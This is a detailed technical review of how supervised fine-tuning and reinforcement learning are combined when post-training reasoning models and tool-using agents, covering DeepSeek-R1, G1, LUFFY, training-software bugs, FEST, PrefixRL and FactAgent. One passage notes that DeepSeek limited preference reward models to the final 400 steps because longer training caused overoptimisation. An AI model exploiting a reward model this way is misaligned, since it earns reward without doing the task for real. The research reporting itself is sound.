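DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, starting with cold-start SFT. To build the demonstrations, DeepSeek sampled several answers from R1-Zero for each of thousands of prompts and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest using those as examples, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the base model on this data for two to three epochs.

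The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.

For the third stage of R1's training, DeepSeek sampled about 600,000 correct reasoning answers from the second-stage model and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then fine-tuned the original DeepSeek-V3-Base on this data instead of continuing from the second-stage model's weights.

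The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a wider range of prompts. DeepSeek limited the use of preference-trained reward models to the final 400 steps, because longer training against them led to overoptimisation.

Guo and colleagues published scores after every stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after cold-start SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
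| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

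Before any reinforcement learning, cold-start SFT raised the base model's AIME score by 43 points, from 15.6% to 59.0%. That is about 70% of what R1-Zero gained in 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. A few thousand examples were enough because they contained reasoning that R1-Zero had already learned through reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues describe the 59.0% as a partial loss of reasoning ability compared with R1-Zero and attribute the loss to the small dataset, but they are comparing it with a model that had already completed its reinforcement learning.

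### What the supervised start changed

The fairest comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning, but the supervised start was not the only difference between them. R1 also had the language reward and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens throughout that round.

The supervised start seems to explain most of the difference between R1 and R1-Zero in following instructions. R1 scored 71.7 on IF-Eval before any reinforcement learning and 72.0 after the first round, while R1-Zero scored 46.6. R1 was also ahead in programming before reinforcement learning, which added another six points.

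In mathematics and science, reinforcement learning did at least as well without the supervised start. The two models tied on MATH-500 and differed by about one problem out of thirty on AIME. R1-Zero scored 14 points higher on CNMO, a Chinese olympiad, and 5 points higher on GPQA Diamond. It also scored higher than the finished R1 on both.

DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might limit exploration, and these two results are consistent with that. They could equally come from the longer answers R1-Zero was allowed in training or from its lack of a language reward. The final AIME and programming scores fit the preprint's contrary claim that a carefully designed cold start improves performance, but two further training stages also contributed to those scores.

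SFT can give a model a readable style, but reinforcement learning can erode it without the language reward. DeepSeek's supplement describes this in a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same cold-start data. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, its mathematics score was about the same and its programming score was slightly lower.

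The evidence that the cold start sped up early training is weaker. In the preprint, DeepSeek says the cold start was meant to prevent an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. In the supplement, it calls the motive "primarily product-driven", since users find a first-person train of thought more engaging. DeepSeek did not publish learning curves comparing the early training of the two models. R1 clearly started from a much higher score, but the number of rollouts this saved is unknown.

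R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, the SFT data 5,000 and R1 itself 41,000. R1's first demonstrations came from R1-Zero, so the whole route took 147,000 GPU-hours. Comparing only the 46,000 for R1 and its SFT data with the 101,000 for R1-Zero would wrongly suggest that a supervised start cut the compute by more than half. A developer can avoid R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours only by getting suitable traces from somewhere else.

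DeepSeek's settings also gave the supervised model less influence over later training than it had in InstructGPT, which used it as the fixed reference for the KL penalty. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, it also set the clipping parameter ε to 10, so a token with probability 0.01 could rise to 0.11 before clipping, compared with 0.012 under the usual ε of 0.2. These loose limits reduce the lasting harm from a supervised start that makes some useful tokens rare, although Guo and colleagues warn that a high ε can make training unstable.

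### Easy and hard problems in G1

A 671-billion-parameter base model is an unusually strong start. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports results for a much smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to only 47.0% on AIME 2024, while SFT alone on R1's 800,000 examples brought it to 72.6%. For this model, imitating a stronger one worked much better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that applying reinforcement learning to its fine-tuned models brought significant further gains, but the preprint gives scores only for the versions trained with SFT alone.

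In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on problems about graphs, which are networks of points and connections. The 50 kinds of task range from counting points to finding a route that visits every point once. They trained the models with GRPO for 300 steps, with and without a supervised start. The supervised start used about 4,500 correct solutions sampled from a 32-billion-parameter model, roughly 90 for each kind of task.

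For the 3-billion-parameter model, the supervised start raised average accuracy after reinforcement learning from 50.1% to 59.8%. For the larger model, its value depended on difficulty. The table gives the published accuracies, along with the highest possible share of mixed groups that each starting accuracy allows for right-or-wrong rewards and the study's groups of five:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Easy tasks | Most challenging tasks |
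|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 57.4% | 3.3% |
| Mixed groups, at most | 92% | 15% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 72.6% | 11.0% |
| Mixed groups, at most | 80% | 44% |
| Accuracy after RL without SFT | 96.9% | 13.7% |
| Accuracy after SFT, then RL | 95.1% | 23.6% |

On easy tasks, the model already produced plenty of right and wrong answers to compare, and SFT slightly reduced the potential signal by making more groups entirely correct. On the hardest tasks, SFT nearly tripled the potential signal. The final accuracies follow the same pattern. The calculation is only a rough guide, because some tasks gave partial credit and the accuracies come from test problems, with answers sampled at a different temperature (a setting that controls how random they are).

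Besides a supervised start, changes to the reinforcement learning can improve results on hard tasks. In another run, Guo, Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on the two harder categories, after the same SFT. Accuracy on the most challenging tasks reached 17.4%, compared with 7.6% when training covered all tasks. The researchers suggest that easy tasks had dominated the updates because they were rewarded frequently. However, the new run also used larger groups and allowed longer answers, so the choice of problems may not explain the whole gain.

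The study also compared two kinds of SFT on the 3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on nearly 100,000 answers without any working gave 53.8% accuracy, while fine-tuning on the 4,500 worked solutions gave 43.6%. Of these two models, the researchers ran reinforcement learning only on the lower-scoring one, which then reached 59.8%, so it remains unclear which was the better start.

SFT on graph problems reduced scores on other subjects, and reinforcement learning on graph problems recovered most or all of the loss:

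| Benchmark | Model | At the start | After SFT | After SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3 billion parameters | 62.2% | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| MATH | 7 billion parameters | 69.8% | 65.8% | 71.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3 billion parameters | 38.5% | 34.9% | 37.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | 44.8% | 48.6% |

The smaller model never fully returned to its starting level, so for that model reinforcement learning only repaired most of the damage from SFT.

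All the G1 models started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, so "without SFT" means without SFT on graph problems. The experiment measures how much task-specific demonstrations help an instruction-tuned model, whereas R1-Zero had no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

### How much supervised training developers use

Other developers have also concluded that this stage should be limited. The 2025 report on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, recommends using few examples and few training steps. Meta removed easy examples from the SFT data for its Llama 4 models because heavy SFT restricted exploration in later reinforcement learning. Both are judgements from practice, and neither gives a specific limit.

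Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives more detailed findings, from a model with 35 billion active parameters and about a trillion in total. Reinforcement learning started without SFT, from a checkpoint that had not been trained on reasoning traces. At first, Microsoft used almost the same prompt as DeepSeek to elicit reasoning before an answer. To limit the compute needed for a weak start, it sampled 16 answers to each problem and generated the full group of 128 only if between 5% and 80% of the first 16 had earned a reward. It also capped answers at 8,000 tokens early on and raised the cap in steps to 128,000.

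Microsoft later used SFT to restart training. Small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model sometimes accumulated until a run collapsed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint often failed, because the damage began many steps before the collapse became visible. Microsoft instead collected answers from the failed run, fine-tuned a fresh checkpoint on them and resumed reinforcement learning. It calls this self-distillation, and also used it to transfer progress to newer base models.

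In extensive ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) on these restarts, Microsoft found that about a million traces were enough to match the model that had produced them. Much larger datasets brought diminishing returns and risked narrowing the model's answers so far that little room for exploration remained. A million traces is hundreds of times more than DeepSeek's few thousand examples, but DeepSeek's cold start prepared a model for its first reinforcement learning, while Microsoft's restarts had to transfer the results of a long run. Microsoft's traces also came from its own model, so they were probably closer to the checkpoint's own outputs than another developer's would have been.

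The choice of traces also affected performance. Including traces from very early in the run reduced performance, and reinforcement learning needed many steps to recover. Using only traces from the final checkpoint also gave weaker results once reinforcement learning resumed. Microsoft AI suggests that traces from several strong checkpoints are more varied and so leave more to explore. For a fixed number of tokens, adding prompts helped more than adding traces for the same prompts, and selecting traces at random worked better than choosing the shortest. Adding traces with wrong final answers to the correct ones made little difference.

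Microsoft also set dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, to a relatively high 15% in the supervised stage. This raised entropy and improved the later reinforcement learning. Microsoft reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so the settings are more useful as ideas to test than as values to copy.

Some researchers change the SFT loss instead of the amount of data. Yu and colleagues explain that maximising the probability of the demonstrated tokens improves imitation but can eliminate the alternatives that reinforcement learning would explore. Newer methods weight tokens so that these alternatives keep much of their relative probability. One makes larger updates on tokens the model is uncertain about than on the rest of the same answer. These methods aim to give reinforcement learning a better starting point, even if the supervised model imitates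 its examples less closely.

### Whether the base model has already seen worked reasoning

R1-Zero's success may depend partly on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned from some reasoning traces during pretraining, according to DeepSeek's supplement. The company trained the base model on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The data also included a large amount of mathematics and code, which, according to the supplement, exposed the model to many reasoning traces. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

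Those traces probably differed a lot from the ones R1-Zero later wrote. The base model's pretraining data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. The data is therefore more likely to have contained ordinary worked solutions than long answers with frequent self-correction. The late rise in R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" supports this, and suggests that reinforcement learning built long, self-correcting answers from shorter steps the base model could already produce.

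Microsoft's model is a stronger test of whether a base model must have seen long AI-written traces before reinforcement learning can work. Microsoft used no synthetic text from language models in pretraining and tried to remove AI-generated material from the data it collected. It then put the model through mid-training, a further stage of text prediction with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. After several rounds of SFT on answers from its own line of models and more reinforcement learning, the finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. Filtering is never complete, but this makes it unlikely that the base model needs to have seen such traces.

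Both developers trained on large amounts of mathematics and code, and textbooks, forum answers and commented code contain plenty of worked reasoning, so neither case shows that a base model can do without it. Pretraining and mid-training can partly replace a supervised start by raising the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. To measure how much long reasoning traces add, a developer would have to train two base models that differ only in whether their data includes them, then run the same reinforcement learning on both.

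## What reinforcement learning costs after a faulty and a corrected supervised stage

Several research groups in 2025 ran a weaker supervised stage than they intended because of bugs in their software. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two such bugs, fixed them and repeated the training. In the corrected runs, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beat newer methods that do both at once, reversing a series of published comparisons.

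### Why researchers combined the two stages

Mixed-policy methods train on demonstrations and the model's own rollouts in a single stage, and are meant to let models learn from problems they never solve on their own. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* that reinforcement learning mostly works with knowledge the model already has, and that demonstrations have to supply the rest. A separate SFT stage also supplies demonstrations, but before anyone knows which problems reinforcement learning will fail on.

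*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds one trace from DeepSeek-R1 to every seven rollouts from the model. If all seven rollouts fail, the group's mean reward is 1/8. Because LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the trace then gets an advantage of 0.875 and each rollout gets −0.125. With plain GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from this prompt. If six of the seven rollouts succeed, the trace's advantage falls to 0.125, so the model imitates the trace less as it improves.

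A demonstration has a different effect inside GRPO than in SFT. LUFFY treats the teacher's probability for each token as 1, so the ratio ρ is simply the model's own probability π. The gradient on the token's raw score is then proportional to π(1 − π), compared with 1 − π in SFT, which makes it tiny for tokens the model finds improbable. In early runs the model reinforced the expert tokens it already found likely and neglected the rest, and entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. To correct this, LUFFY replaces π in the objective with π/(π + 0.1). The gradients below leave out the advantage, which multiplies both LUFFY columns:

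| Token's probability | SFT | LUFFY without the correction | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

With the correction, rare tokens get the largest updates again, as they do in SFT, though the updates are much smaller.

The other methods combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differently. ReLIFT, from Ma and colleagues, alternates between the two. It collects problems that the model fails during reinforcement learning and fine-tunes on demonstrations for them. *SRFT* (2025) adds a supervised and a reinforcement loss in every batch and uses entropy to set their weights. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) presents Prefix-RFT, in which the model continues from the opening part of a demonstration. That part starts at 95% of the demonstration's length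 and shrinks during training, so the model gradually imitates less and explores more. HPT uses SFT for prompts on which every rollout fails and GRPO for all others.

These methods seemed to work. According to the project documentation copied in Ecosyste.ms' *LUFFY* (2025), LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1 for SFT alone and 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. LUFFY took 616 GPU-hours, compared with 1,040 for the two-stage run.

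### An optimiser that ignored most of the batch

A GPU often can't hold a whole batch of long answers at once, so the software splits the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients together. The optimiser then uses the sum to update the model's weights once. Developers can save more GPU memory by keeping the optimiser in the computer's main memory, which is called CPU offloading, but the software then has to copy the gradients there from the GPU.

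DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, made this copy only after the first micro-batch. It kept adding up the later gradients on the GPU but never passed them to the optimiser. The optimiser therefore updated the model using only the first micro-batch, and the program gave no error.

LUFFY's published SFT command sets a batch of 64 examples on eight GPUs with one example per micro-batch, so each GPU processes eight micro-batches per step. With the bug, the optimiser would use only 8 of the 64 examples. If the software reshuffles the data before each of the three epochs, the chance that a given demonstration ever affects the weights is 1 − (7/8)³, or about a third. The optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients by their recent size, so the bug probably did more harm by discarding data and making the steps noisier than by shrinking them.

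The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 with *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a change meant to correct an earlier mistake in adding up gradients. Limozin wrote the repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, and noted there that a commenter on the 2024 change had already pointed out the problem. DeepSpeed's maintainers accepted the repair and later had to fix a related fault that kept only the last gradient, described in *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*.

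### A loss that averaged averages

SFT should average the loss over all answer tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF, the training framework that LUFFY's developers used for SFT, instead averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* illustrates the error with a batch of 16 tokens, split into micro-batches of 10 and 6. Each token should have a weight of 1/16, but averaging twice gives each token in the longer micro-batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the shorter one a weight of 1/12.

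The distortion can be much larger for reasoning traces, whose lengths vary widely. With one answer per micro-batch, each token in a 1,000-token answer counts eight times as much as a token in an 8,000-token answer. The code came from pretraining, where the error is harmless because the software packs every micro-batch with the same number of tokens. Limozin and colleagues found the same mistake in another framework, Llama-Factory, and in early versions of verl, the framework the mixed-policy methods run in.

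To separate the effects, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics, on the dataset that LUFFY's developers had assembled. It has about 46,000 problems, each with a correct DeepSeek-R1 trace of at most 8,192 tokens. They ran each version three times and averaged five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro:

| Software for SFT | Average score | Standard deviation over runs |
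|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss corrected | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimiser corrected | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Corrected verl, written independently | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimiser bug accounts for nearly all of the drop in performance. Correcting the loss function adds only 0.6 to 0.8 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with three runs, although it did make the training loss less erratic. The repaired OpenRLHF closely matches verl, which is good evidence that no other large bug remains in either.

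The two bugs account for slightly more than half of the gap between LUFFY's published SFT baseline and the corrected version. On the five mathematics benchmarks in both sets of results, the published baseline averaged 44.7, the faulty rerun 49.3 and the corrected version 54.8. The remaining 4.6 points therefore come from some other difference in training or testing.

A supervised stage can be equally weak without any bug. SRFT used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large for its SFT baseline. Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings in correct software and again got an average of 48.3.

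### Reinforcement learning from each start

Limozin and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning from two supervised models, one faulty and one correct. The run from the correct model started with a higher reward and ended with a higher score, so reinforcement learning did not make up for the fault.

They give no benchmark scores for the faulty start after reinforcement learning, but LUFFY's documentation allows a comparison. Its two-stage run averaged 48.2 on six benchmarks after 1,040 GPU-hours, 4 points below what corrected SFT scores on the same benchmarks without any reinforcement learning (52.2). The comparison is only a rough one, because LUFFY's developers used a separate set of problems for reinforcement learning and the bugs explain only part of their low baseline.

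In this case, the supervised model with the better score was also the better starting point for reinforcement learning. The optimiser bug leaves a model undertrained, which lowers its success rate and has no obvious benefit. If a model is overtrained instead, a good score can be misleading about how well reinforcement learning will work.

Limozin and colleagues next compared corrected SFT and 500 steps of GRPO with five mixed-policy methods. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with little mathematics in its pretraining:

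| Training | Qwen, six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen, three benchmarks outside mathematics | Llama, five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
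| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

On Llama, even SFT without reinforcement learning beat every mixed-policy method by at least 12 points. LUFFY's training reward stayed largely flat for 500 steps in the rerun, although Yan, Li and colleagues had presented the method as a way to train Llama on problems where ordinary reinforcement learning fails.

The two-stage run on Llama began reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60%, high enough that up to 98% of groups of eight rollouts contained both right and wrong answers. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never exceeded 30%. The model had to learn mathematics from one demonstration per group in LUFFY, or from occasional SFT updates in ReLIFT, while most of the computation went into rollouts that failed. On Qwen, reinforcement learning after SFT started above 80%, which neither LUFFY nor ReLIFT ever reached.

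These training rewards make the two-stage method look somewhat better than it is. Limozin and colleagues used the same 46,000 problems for both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the supervised model had already seen a worked solution to each problem three times. Some of its early reward may come from remembering those solutions. The benchmark scores don't have this problem.

The mixed-policy scores are less certain than the two-stage ones, which average three independent runs. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each and took the other scores from the original papers, which used a different prompt template for Llama. On Qwen, the LUFFY rerun scored 3.8 points below the published 50.1, but even the published score is below that of corrected SFT alone. The lead on Llama is too large for differences between seeds to explain. The ranking among the mixed-policy methods is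 much less reliable.

The developers of the mixed-policy methods don't appear to have published a reply. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm every SFT set-up. ReLIFT's developers used Llama-Factory, which the bugs affect, but did not release their exact configuration, and HPT's developers did not list their SFT settings. Nobody has reported what happens if a mixed-policy method starts from a properly trained supervised model, where it could still improve the results.

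### How much computation each route needs

Limozin and colleagues estimate compute by counting arithmetic operations. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and computing the gradient takes four more. For a model with N parameters and an answer of D tokens, training on a demonstration therefore takes 6ND operations. Training on a rollout takes 8ND, because the model has to generate it first.

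SFT used 46,000 traces for three epochs, with an average length of 4,200 tokens. At 7 billion parameters, that is

6 × 7×10⁹ × 4,200 × 138,000 ≈ 2.43 × 10¹⁹ operations.

One step of reinforcement learning processes 128 prompts with eight rollouts each. Fifty steps at the same answer length add 1.20 × 10¹⁹. The paper gives no total for the 500-step run, but the same formula puts it at about 14.5 × 10¹⁹:

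| Training on Qwen | Operations (× 10¹⁹) | Model's own rollouts | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 3.63 | 51,200 | 55.6 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 14.5 | 512,000 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 6.65 | 448,000 | 46.3 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 8.76 | 512,000 | 48.8 |

The run that scored 57.0 therefore used the most compute of the four, more than twice as much as LUFFY. Only the short run used less compute than the mixed-policy methods. It used 45% less than LUFFY and still scored 2.4 points above SRFT, the best mixed-policy method. The first 50 steps raised the score by 3.4 points, while the next 450 added 1.4 points and took nine times as much compute.

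Starting with SFT on long traces also increases the computation each rollout needs. After SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the Qwen model wrote about 5,000 tokens per answer, and reinforcement learning gradually cut this to 3,700. LUFFY's rollouts averaged 2,200 tokens. The short run saves computation because it needs about a ninth as many rollouts.

The learning rate is a weakness in the comparison. Limozin and colleagues raised it from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the short run but kept the original settings for LUFFY and ReLIFT. These mixed methods might also reach their final scores sooner with larger updates. Operation counts understate the time spent on rollouts, since a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished demonstration at once. Measuring time instead would probably favour the short run even more.

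These totals exclude the cost of writing the 46,000 traces. That doesn't affect the ranking, because all the methods used the same dataset, but the cost would matter to a developer who starts without traces.

### A science score near chance

After corrected SFT, the Qwen model scored 24.6% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised this to 40.6%, and the score had already reached 39.6% after 50 steps. Such a short run on mathematics can't have added much graduate-level science knowledge. More likely, the supervised model already contained knowledge that its answers didn't reflect, and reinforcement learning changed how it used or presented that knowledge.

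GPQA also accounts for most of the improvement outside mathematics, contributing 5.3 points of the 7.5-point rise in the average over three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro rose from 50.2% to 55.1%, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 82.5% to 84.0%. Testing generalisation only after SFT would have greatly underestimated this starting model.

SRFT has the best published average outside mathematics, at 62.5 compared with 59.9 for the two-stage run. This is the only result in the comparison that favours mixing, and it is a single score that Limozin and colleagues did not reproduce.

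### A proof that the stages interfere

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each undo some of the other's gains. They conclude that developers should treat the two as a joint optimisation problem, which seems to support mixed-policy methods.

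Their first theorem assumes that the supervised model matches the distribution of demonstrations exactly. Once reinforcement learning with penalty strength β reaches the optimum given earlier for InstructGPT, the SFT loss has risen by

log Z − r̄/β, averaged over prompts,

where r̄ is the supervised model's average reward and Z is its average value of exp(r/β). Because the exponential function is convex, Z is at least exp(r̄/β), so the change is never negative.

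A rise in SFT loss is a poor guide to the model's quality. Suppose half of the supervised model's answers are right, with reward 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 1. Reinforcement learning raises the share of right answers to 73%, but the SFT loss rises by 0.12 nats because the model reproduces the wrong half of its demonstrations less often. If all the demonstrations had been right, the loss would not have changed.

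Under the second theorem, the reward must fall if reinforcement learning has reached a maximum of the reward and SFT then moves the model at least a minimum distance away. The proof assumes that reward drops in proportion to the distance from that maximum, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If anything, the result suggests a risk for methods like ReLIFT, which return to SFT after reinforcement learning, although ReLIFT does so long before the reward has reached a maximum.

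Niu and colleagues tested SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and the reverse order, on Qwen3-0.6B, which had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. SFT loss rose above the base model's level once reinforcement learning began. When SFT came second, it lowered accuracy to about 67%, below the base model's accuracy of about 69%. They did not train a mixed-policy model, so neither the proofs nor the experiment shows that mixing gives better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A joint objective would also have to trade off the two goals.

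### When demonstrations are scarce

In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) use 128 demonstrations, compared with the 46,000 traces that Limozin and colleagues had. Their method, FEST, runs GRPO on a large set of problems that have final answers but no worked solutions. On the 128 problems with demonstrations, it adds a DPO loss that treats the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own rollout as the rejected one.

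With so few examples, the main danger is memorisation. The DPO gradient reduces it automatically, because its weight is

σ(β(r⁻ − r⁺)),

where r⁺ and r⁻ measure how much more probable the demonstration and the rollout have become since training began. The weight starts at 0.5. With β = 0.01, it falls to 0.05 once the demonstration has gained 300 nats on the rollout, which is less than 0.04 nats per token for an answer of 8,000 tokens.

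The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 600 steps. One version of FEST averaged 42.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, and the other, which replaces part of the DPO loss with GRPO, averaged 42.4. Plain reinforcement learning averaged 39.8, while ReLIFT, HPT and LUFFY scored between 37.9 and 40.5 with the same 128 demonstrations as FEST. FEST also scored highest on MMLU-Pro, and it beat plain reinforcement learning when it used two other random sets of 128 demonstrations and a curated set of 257.

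Contrasting demonstrations with the model's own rollouts seems essential. When the researchers only added SFT on the 128 demonstrations, with the same declining weight, the average was 39.9, about the same as without demonstrations. They omitted SFT on its own from the main comparison because it was not competitive, and they did not include a run of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. FEST is therefore promising for developers with very few traces, but it doesn't contradict the result with 46,000 traces. Most of the evidence also comes from one small model.

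This study found another weak baseline in the earlier work. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1 × 10⁻⁶, plain reinforcement learning matched ReLIFT trained with the full set of demonstrations. Some of the reported advantage of mixing over reinforcement learning alone may therefore have come from a baseline learning rate that was too low.

### When the problems are very hard

Demonstrations can also be scarce because the model almost never solves the problems. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, studied problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B failed in nearly all of 512 attempts. They sampled from this model until they had one correct trace per problem. SFT on so few traces raised pass@1 but quickly reduced entropy, and pass@64 fell after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

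Their alternative, PrefixRL, adds the opening of a correct trace to the problem, lets the model finish the solution, and updates only on the part the model wrote, so the model is never trained to imitate the traces. Accuracy stays near zero until the opening includes the key idea and then jumps, so they choose openings long enough to give a reasonable success rate. They also train on the original problems without these openings.

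A model that can solve a whole problem should also be able to finish a correct partial solution to it. Setlur and colleagues use this to analyse training on a set that combines the original problems with versions that include a partial solution. They prove that the best model for the combined set is also the best for the original problems, provided that some model in the class can reproduce the traces from which the partial solutions are taken. In practice, training only on the versions with partial solutions also improved performance on the same problems without them.

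PrefixRL needed half as much computation as SFT followed by reinforcement learning to reach the same training reward, even counting the computation used to find the traces. Its final accuracy on the training problems was more than three times as high, and at equal compute its pass@1 on AIME 2025 was 12% higher. Setlur and colleagues expect that a much larger set of traces would remove the entropy problem but require more computation at the start. Limozin and colleagues started with such a set, written by a much stronger model, which may explain why SFT worked well in their experiments but poorly in these.

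## Tool-using agents trained with and without a supervised stage

In most of the cases so far, a model writes one answer and a program checks its final result. An agent works in steps. It writes an action, such as a search query or a change to a customer's order. A program carries out the action and returns the result, and the agent chooses its next action. This sequence is called an episode, and the reward usually comes only at the end.

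An agent's action must be in the fixed format required by the program that executes it. One missing bracket can make the action unusable, whereas a rambling solution to a mathematics problem can still earn full reward if the final number is right. If each action is valid with independent probability v, all n actions in an episode are valid with probability vⁿ. At v = 0.9, that is 43% of episodes with eight actions and 3% of episodes with 33. Some environments return an error message and let the agent try again, so fewer episodes may fail than these figures imply.

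Invalid actions also make rewards rarer. Suppose an agent would solve 10% of its tasks if all its actions were valid, but only 43% of its episodes contain no invalid actions. Its success rate is then 4.3%, and the share of eight-rollout groups with both successes and failures falls from 57% to 30%. Long episodes are also harder to learn from because GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so a good search becomes less likely when the episode ends in a wrong answer.

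### Similar accuracy and fewer collapses in FactAgent

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, a search agent that answers factual questions from a copy of Wikipedia. At each step the model writes its reasoning and then exactly one action in JSON, a text format that programs can parse. It can search, store facts from the latest search result, or answer, and it has at most eight steps.

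The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 500 steps of GRPO with groups of six rollouts. Besides the reward for the final answer, FactAgent gets a reward for storing useful facts. If a fact appears in N of a group's rollouts and S of those succeed, its estimated usefulness is

(S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − the group's success rate.

A fact that appears in three rollouts, all successful, in a group where half succeed, therefore scores 0.375.

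For the cold start, the researchers sampled episodes from the same untrained model and kept 600 that ended in a correct answer and followed the format strictly. That is even fewer examples than the few thousand in DeepSeek-R1's cold start. The scores are averages over seven test sets with 51,713 questions in total:

| Training | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9% |
| SFT only | 32.3% |
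| RL only | 51.2% |
| SFT, then RL | 49.5% |
| RL only, without the reward for useful facts | 40.5% |

The researchers call the two final accuracies comparable. The test has so many questions that the choice of questions can't explain the 1.7-point gap, but two training runs that differ only in random seed could easily end that far apart. The reward for useful facts mattered much more than the supervised stage, adding 10.7 points.

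The supervised stage did affect stability. Training without it sometimes collapsed partway, and the model then wrote garbled JSON that no program could execute. The researchers never saw this in runs that began with SFT. They give neither the number of runs nor the number of collapses, so the size of the benefit is unknown. If there were only three runs with SFT, for example, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collapses even if the true collapse rate were 63%.

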